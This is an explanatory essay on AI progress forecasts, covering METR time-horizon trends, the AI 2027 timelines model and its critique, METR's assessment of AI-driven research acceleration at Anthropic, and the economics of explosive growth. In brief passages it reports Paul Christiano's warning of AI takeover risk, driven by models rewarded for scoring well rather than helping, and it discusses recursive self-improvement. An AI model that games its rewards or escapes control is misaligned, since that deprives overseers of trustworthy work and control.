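The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR treats the times people take to complete its tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which at the recent pace would move a forecast date by about four months. The check could not rule out that METR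 gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope.

Some doublings of task length may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons would have risen quickly as models passed through the easy range even if their ability was improving steadily. But the best models had left that range by early 2025, so this effect can't explain the fast growth since then.

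### From 16 hours to a working year

The table starts in May 2026, with the best 50% horizon assumed to be exactly 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching it takes about seven doublings (log₂ 125 = 6.97). The last column starts from the best 80% horizon that METR had measured by then, about three hours, so reaching a working year takes 9.4 doublings.

| Time per doubling | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
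|---|---|---|
| 7 months | June 2030 | November 2031 |
| 105 days | May 2028 | January 2029 |
| 105 days, then 10% less each time | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| 105 days, then 10% more each time | February 2029 | July 2030 |

In the first three rows, AI reaches a one-year horizon at 50% success between late 2027 and mid-2030. The two 105-day rows that speed up and slow down use the same data and differ only in a guess about the future, yet their dates at 80% success are more than two years apart. Kokotajlo now requires a one-year horizon at 80% success for an Automated Coder, and Lifland requires a longer one, which makes that guess matter even more.

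There are reasons to expect growth to speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) used a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer scale it up as quickly. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

The argument for acceleration is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. This depends on AI's success rate falling no faster than people's as tasks get longer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with people on this measure, though the data are noisy. Even if AI did beat people at every length, METR's chart wouldn't show an infinite horizon, because METR grades AI on its own success rate, not on whether it beats people.

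### The April 2025 timelines model

The forecast published with *AI 2027* used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first, time-horizon extension, started with AI that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes, and assumed this task length would first double in 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need to handle ten-year tasks, while co-author Nikola Jurkovic guessed six-week tasks. Each gave roughly 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth in task length and 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The simulation then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up its own development.

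The authors preferred the second method, benchmarks and gaps. They estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems from METR. They then extended the time-horizon trend to month-long coding projects with clear instructions and automatic feedback, and added time for the remaining gaps, such as handling more complex code and becoming cheap and fast enough. In their central estimates, the gaps added about two years, before accounting for any AI speedup.

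The forecast's own contributors disagreed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote it, expected superhuman coders to take about three times longer.

### titotal's critique and the reply

The physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code in mid-2025 and objected most strongly to the curve with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction α less, the horizon after t months is:

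H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon. When t reaches T/α, the bracketed term is zero and the horizon is infinite. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, that happens after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's horizon of ten years, or 20,000 working hours.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
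|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the second curve, an AI that can barely do anything becomes a superhuman coder only eight months later than one that can do 15-minute tasks. A Reddit user set the starting task length to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because the simulation also included runs with slower growth.

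titotal also ran the model backward and found that it did not match the past well. Its formula for AI speedups implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. A graph that the *AI 2027* authors shared, with the faster curve passing neatly through METR's data, did not come from the model at all. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

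For the second method, the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use the result. They instead entered their own saturation dates, which Lifland said the fit had informed.

METR's data had only 11 points, too few to identify one curve. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves that matched those points about equally well. By 2030, the length of tasks AI can complete reaches infinity on one curve and a few months on the other.

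Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the errors and promised to correct most of them. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged critics to build a better model. At first they said the critique would not change their medians much, but they later added that the corrections might.

Lifland had been working on a revised model before the critique appeared. In it, he treated the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time as uncertain and moved his median for a superhuman coder to 2030. He also dropped an argument for acceleration that titotal had shown supported the opposite conclusion. The revised model kept shrinking doubling times, and the current model still allows them.

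The measurements since then don't clearly favor either side. The authors' graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but the best measured value had reached only about three hours by May 2026. The model's central curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, gives 2.4 hours for May 2026 before any allowance for AI speedups. A constant doubling time gives 1.9 hours if it is 4.5 months and 54 minutes if it is 7 months. Progress was therefore slower than the graph showed and slightly faster than the curve that titotal criticized. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would also fit the measurements, so the shape of the curve is still uncertain.

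Specialists have both underestimated and overestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, she raised it to more than 100 hours; by then she worked at METR. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a working week falls between the two forecasts.

### A forecast without time horizons

The simpler model in METR's note of February 2026, by Thomas Kwa, avoids the guess about shrinking doublings that could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It links effective compute directly to the share of AI research that AI can do. If f is that share and E is effective compute, then:

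f / (1 − f) is proportional to E^v

A larger v means that each gain in effective compute automates more work. A rough version of Kwa's calculation uses the midpoints of the ranges in the note. AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, so f/(1 − f) was 0.6. At 99% automation the ratio is 99, which is 165 times as high. With 1/v at 2.85, reaching 99% takes 165^2.85, or about 2 million, times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 2-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full model allows for slower chip growth after 2029 and for AI speeding up research, and its median is 2032.

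The answer still depends on v. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, which gives dates from early 2029 to mid-2034 in the rough calculation. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses and says one of the two main uncertainties is how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks. Dropping time horizons therefore avoids the problem of the curve's shape, but it is still uncertain whether better test results mean more useful work.

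### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. Most jobs involve other people, unstated context and goals that are hard to score, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. Poor work can also pass an automatic check. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because of low quality or broken conventions.

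AI might improve faster on clean tasks because reinforcement learning needs a quick, dependable signal of success, which a coding test provides and a choice of research direction doesn't. METR therefore added more open-ended work to its tests in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

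Data from inside OpenAI give some idea of the size of the gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the inference systems that run finished models.

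At 80% success the gap looks larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with the companies' figures for the same models. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. But an 80% horizon is easily distorted on real work. If a fifth of the tasks employees assign at every length are impossible, perhaps because the AI lacks access to a file, no AI can exceed 80% success at any length.

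How much this delays a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at 105 days each would postpone every date by about 17 months. That is a long delay for a forecast of 2027, but it would account for little of the disagreement between 2027 and 2050. If horizons on messy work grow more slowly, the delay has no fixed size, and METR's chart could keep rising for years without AI taking over a research job.

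METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels, which supports the idea of a stable gap between them. On the evaluation-design tasks, the best models also went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Naam, however, finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, though five months at one company is a short record.

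Cotra suggests that AI may not need a year-long horizon. Most projects are collections of shorter tasks, so AI managers might divide a project into 80-hour pieces for other AIs to complete. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly could itself take two months, and METR's older tasks barely test the sort of judgment needed to split it. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

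## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Extending a trend line to a date assumes that the causes of the trend will keep acting at the same rate. If AI has become one of those causes, the line should bend upward. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave 2047 as their combined date for machines that can do every task. Suppose they were right that about 20 years of work remain at the pace of the early 2020s. If AI permanently doubles that pace, the wait falls to ten years. If the pace keeps doubling every year after that, companies complete two years' worth of progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, and they finish during the fourth. Different assumptions about how strongly AI speeds up AI development could therefore explain much of the gap between the surveys and *AI 2027*.

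### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Whether the loop from better software to better AI researchers and back speeds up depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With r for that number, S for software efficiency and E for all the effort so far:

S ∝ E^r

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research it does each month. If r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, progress accelerates even without new chips. When r is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the extra research can make up for.

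| Doublings of software per doubling of effort (r) | Each doubling of software, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Takes 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 5 years |
| 1.5 | Takes 21% less time | 26 months |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 20 months |

The main limit is the supply of chips for experiments. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the labor in this model raises research effort by only 46%. The loop then accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If labor couldn't substitute for chips at all, no value of r would be high enough.

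The AI Futures Model's median estimates imply a high r, about 3.2, but the loop still slows down because doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about 19%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess at these quantities from public models and what companies chose to announce. The best evidence from inside a company is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

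METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
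| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval understates how uncertain the result is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit about equally well. From the index alone, one could reasonably conclude that progress had barely accelerated.

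The figure of 1.4 is doubtful for different reasons. METR says it may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Newer internal models continued the faster trend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

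METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much AI contributed. They also told METR that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although they see "signs of life".

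Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

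The weight the overall figure deserves therefore depends partly on METR's independence. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also admits that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. But it has publicly criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

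Anthropic's position has moved toward METR's. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it said the true factor could plausibly be higher, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

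### Faster progress and faster workers

METR's figure of 2 and the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI alone both describe the progress of a whole company. Doubling that progress takes far more than doubling each worker's productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in two steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

First, AI improves through both better software and more training compute, and researchers speed up only the software. If each normally accounts for half of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

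pace of progress = ½ × software speedup + ½

Doubling the overall pace therefore takes a software speedup of 3. If software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress, a speedup of 2.5 is enough. Second, software progress needs experiments as well as people. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the software speedup is only the square root of the labor uplift.

| Labor uplift | Software speedup | Pace of overall progress |
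|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up the company by about 15%. AI would have to make researchers nearly six times as productive to speed up the company by a factor of 1.7.

Cotra estimates a labor uplift of roughly 4 to 9, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. She then raises it to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. An uplift of 10 is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day.

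### Do direct measurements show gains that large?

Controlled trials have found much smaller gains, or none. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) has since found signs that newer models speed developers up, but the method is becoming less reliable as the tools improve.

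METR (2026) regards the speedup estimated in its follow-up trial as a likely lower bound because developers increasingly don't want to work without AI. Some of the keenest users don't take part, and others withhold the tasks that AI would help with most. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which may have changed who took part.

Other methods give larger numbers. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The saving on a whole job must be smaller, because people give AI the tasks it does well, including some they would never have done by hand.

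In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked AI users how AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group surveyed, possibly because they remembered how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial.

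In October, Anthropic employees put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. Cotra notes that this is close to her own estimate of 10, but the employees' figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Respondents may have been thinking of the tasks that went well, or of writing code rather than the whole job. Under the stricter reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 4 would mean the company is indifferent between having AI and having technical staff who each work four times as fast.

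Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR converts this into research productivity with a formula like the one in Cotra's second step. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and a line of code is worth as much as before, their productivity has risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The factor is also above 2 in several other models.

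The formula's weak assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In its October securities filing, Anthropic reported that its engineers each produced more than 45 times as much code in the third quarter as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September. By the same formula, productivity would have risen 6.7 times. The two baselines differ, but a jump from 2.8 to 6.7 within one quarter more likely means that code has become easier to produce and therefore less valuable. Redwood Research quotes a similar argument that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers might become less than twice as productive, because AI lets them produce a lot of code that has very little value.

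Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude doesn't necessarily speed up the tasks it leads. Still, a small bias in the ratings couldn't explain such a rapid rise.

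All of the figures on research productivity so far come from one company or from METR's own staff, but data from OpenAI also suggest that progress is speeding up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports OpenAI's loss over time on a test made from the company's own code. METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This is a less ambiguous sign of faster progress than Anthropic's index, since nobody has to decide how hard the tasks are. But it doesn't show that AI caused the speedup, because a few good ideas from people could produce the same curve.

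### How much of the credit belongs to chips?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, if labor uplift and experimental compute both rise by a factor of K, software progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of that speedup and chips 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labor's 55% share attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI.

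A share of 44% means that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.4, using the same conversion as for the AI Futures Project's 1.7. This share also weakens Cotra's inference, which assumes that experimental compute kept growing at its old rate. If compute rose in step with labor uplift, an uplift of 2.5 to 3, far below 10, would be enough to double the pace of progress. An uplift of that size would fit METR's survey much better than it would fit Anthropic's Slack polls.

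Employees' comments to METR are compatible with this. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. More experiments normally need more chips. The weak point is that chips are scarce and expensive, and Anthropic would have had to buy many more or divert them from training and paying customers. If it couldn't do so fast enough, AI deserves more of the credit.

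For 2026, it is fair to count the extra chips as an effect of AI too, since the company wouldn't have wanted them without AI researchers to use them. But the distinction between software and chips still matters for a forecast, because copying software is nearly free, while a second doubling of experimental compute requires twice as many additional chips as the first.

### What forecasters concluded

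Cotra calls the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the past couple of years. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She presents growing acceleration as a reasonable default, since better AI should speed up researchers further.

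A speedup in AI research could compound in at least two ways, with very different results, and a single observed doubling of speed is consistent with both. Suppose that two years' worth of progress at the old pace was enough to double the speed. If every further doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next takes 12 months, the one after that 6 months, then 3, and the whole endless series fits into two years. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the last, the next takes four years' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and the one after that takes eight years' worth at four times the old pace. Every doubling then takes two years, which is still very fast but without runaway acceleration.

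Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had put its speedup at 1.5 or more. He thinks anyone who made a large update in November had been ignoring what people inside the companies were saying. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on AI-led research and concluded that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz agrees that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but he doesn't treat that date as settled. The estimates could be wrong, progress could hit a bottleneck, and governments or the companies themselves could stop it.

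The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, said in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. His main worry was that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people. His claim concerns danger more than speed, but the three-year window makes sense only if AI improves very quickly.

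Davidson thinks the evidence rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which research can go no faster than its scarcest input. If that view were right, extra labor would have achieved little while compute grew at its usual rate, but progress doubled. Tadepalli's argument weakens this conclusion, because Anthropic may also have had more chips for experiments. A shortage of chips could still appear later, and the benefits of some algorithms may be visible only in very large training runs, so that researchers can't discover them any faster than the company can build data centers. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way" whether full automation would lead to accelerating progress.

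Andrew O'Shei, a software developer, is more skeptical. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) writes that AI can cut the time to write and debug an experiment from days to hours, but "validating those ideas still requires cluster time, power, and clean data". He expects faster labor to put more pressure on hardware and on checking results. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's opposite finding, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

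### From twice as fast to runaway progress

The acceleration so far may largely be a one-time gain from faster coding. Once writing code takes almost no time, further gains have to come from the rest of the job, such as deciding which experiments to run and understanding their results. AI is weaker at this work, as METR's evaluation-design tasks showed. The acceleration can continue if AI improves there as quickly as it did at coding. Otherwise, progress could settle at two or three times the old pace.

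Even holding a doubled pace requires AI to keep improving. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips made up for ideas getting harder to find. At the faster pace, ideas get harder to find more quickly while hiring goes on as before, so AI has to add more each year. If models stopped getting better at research, the company would keep its current uplift, but progress would gradually slow toward its earlier rate.

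The index could also understate or overstate progress. Anthropic's models already get nearly full marks on many of the index's benchmarks, which leaves little room to show further improvement. The remaining tasks have clear answers, so scores could keep rising twice as fast as before while the skills that matter most for the loop improve more slowly.

Measurements in 2027 should help distinguish these possibilities. If labor uplift keeps rising while the pace of progress stays near 2, chips or harder ideas are limiting research, and forecasts that assume compounding will give dates that are too early. If the pace rises to 3 or 4 without a matching rise in experimental compute, the feedback loop is strong enough to matter despite those limits. Davidson points out that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even without an accelerating loop, and he doesn't think the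 world could handle that either.

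## How quickly would capable AI raise output?

Even if the feedback loop works and an AI company has a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, many economists would still expect US growth to stay in single digits for another decade. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) explains the reasons in detail. Moll is a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics. Imas is a University of Chicago professor and Google DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics (*What remains scarce after AGI*, podcast interview, 2026).

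Both think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But they call economic growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

They challenge forecasts from inside the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year. Aschenbrenner wrote of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Some insiders give lower figures. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, says US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That would be growth of roughly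 7% a year from about $31 trillion in 2025, and some of it could be inflation.

Moll and Imas begin by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of only 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. At 30% a year, the economy would be 51 times as large. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would then have to rise to 6.1% a year for people to be twice as rich by year 15, or about 25% for them to be ten times as rich. This arithmetic is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it won't change the mind of someone who has pictured factories building factories and expects a tenfold rise.

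### Five conditions for an explosion

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows explosive growth, and they derive it from a textbook model in which machines replace workers. But they object that such models rest on five implicit assumptions, all of which must hold.

| What double-digit growth needs | What could prevent it | What would defeat the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | Firms and institutions change slowly | New AI-run firms replace the slow ones |
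| High spending on whatever AI automates | Money moves to human services and scarce materials | Machines can supply nearly everything people want |
| Someone to buy the output, and firms that invest to make it | Workers lose the income they would have spent | Owners or governments spend and invest the gains |
| No cyber incidents that destroy economic value | AI helps attackers | Defenders keep up |
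| Explosive technical progress from automated research | Experiments take time and ideas get harder to find | Research gains spread well beyond software |

The history of electricity supports doubts about fast automation. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920 (Inference Magazine, *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*). AI has spread faster, but use remains light. In a survey of 6,000 executives by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues, about 70% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week (Princeton's summary, 2026). The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that only about a third of companies have begun to scale up their AI programs.

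These figures describe tools that people have to learn to use. An AI that could run a whole project might spread differently. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes work by Imas and co-authors that separates competence at individual tasks from the ability to coordinate work within a firm. A company whose AI has only the first ability must fit it into existing routines. AI with both abilities could run the new firms that Bayesian Investor expects to displace slow adopters. Electric motors could not run firms, so the time electricity took to spread would then be a poor guide to how quickly AI will.

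The condition may also be stricter than necessary. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* found that in the *GATE* model, with default settings, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This result surprised Epoch AI itself, and Cunningham's collection gives slower growth for the same model, so the 30% threshold is uncertain.

The doubt about spending is harder to answer. As goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and fast growth in a shrinking share adds little to the total. Suppose the output of automated goods rises 30% a year and nothing else grows. The economy grows 15% a year while those goods make up half of spending, but only 3% once they make up a tenth. Something similar happened in farming, which employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today, according to *The task is not the job*.

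Imas expects the money to move to what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, care, hospitality and live performance. Customers there are partly paying for the human. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, the premium people would pay for an exclusive good halved when a machine had made it. That is good evidence about exclusive goods, but not about whether a patient would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were safer and cost a tenth as much. Bayesian Investor replies that once general-purpose robots can do the remaining work, human labor is no longer the bottleneck, so economists' estimates of how much it limits output stop mattering. Scarce land and materials would still matter, though they leave room for growth of around 20% a year by the estimates in the explosive-growth models.

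*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that full automation must send a mass-market economy into decline because workers and customers are the same people. In the extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, while GDP is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. Workers as a group therefore earn about what they would have earned without AI (45% of 132.4 is 59.6), and the extra income goes to owners of capital. Growth continues only if those owners spend or invest it.

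They might invest it in more machines, which is how the models produce explosive growth. A reader commenting on *AI industrial takeoff*, a post about how fast robots could multiply, accepts that this is technically possible but doubts that it is a normal extension of today's economy, since consumers have to want the products. But a government afraid of losing a war can invest without consumer demand. In the *AI 2027* scenario, robot factories multiply because two states are racing each other.

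Cyberattacks look like the weakest of the five objections. A single attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would lower growth that year and raise it during the recovery. To keep growth under 10% for a decade, attacks would have to keep getting worse or deter firms from using AI at all.

More research hasn't reliably meant faster growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that inventors' share of the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s who sees more graduates, cheaper computing and faster travel, and predicts that growth will double. Growth slumped instead. AI's effect on research could also vary by field. EconoTimes reports scenarios in which AI takes over the nonphysical part of research, and output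 doubles in some fields but rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics.

But double-digit growth may not need explosive research. Moll and Imas's textbook example relies on machines replacing labor, and in the Korinek study's extreme scenario, the feedback from ideas contributes almost nothing to the 15% growth. If explosive research, the last condition, is optional, then it is too strong to say that all the conditions must hold.

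The conditions are related, so they are more likely to all hold than if they were independent. Five independent conditions with a 60% chance each would all hold only 8% of the time. AI good enough to automate the whole economy could probably also do much of the messy work that would otherwise absorb people's spending, and would help with research too. The argument that the whole set is improbable is stronger on timing, because everything has to happen within 15 years.

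In *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu points out that poorer countries catching up with rich ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. So factories, roads and workers' habits can change that fast. But those countries could copy technology that others had already tested and sell their output to richer customers abroad, and a country at the frontier is less able to do either.

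RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Annual growth was higher in the second world, by 3.8 percentage points on average and 2.6 at the median. RAND presents these figures as an upper bound because it assumes that developers make the AI safe and deploy it successfully. If the assisted world grew at about 2%, growth even with full replacement would be between 4.6% and 5.8%, close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

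### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people will shape AI's effects through ordinary institutions over decades and can stay in control of it, not that AI is minor.

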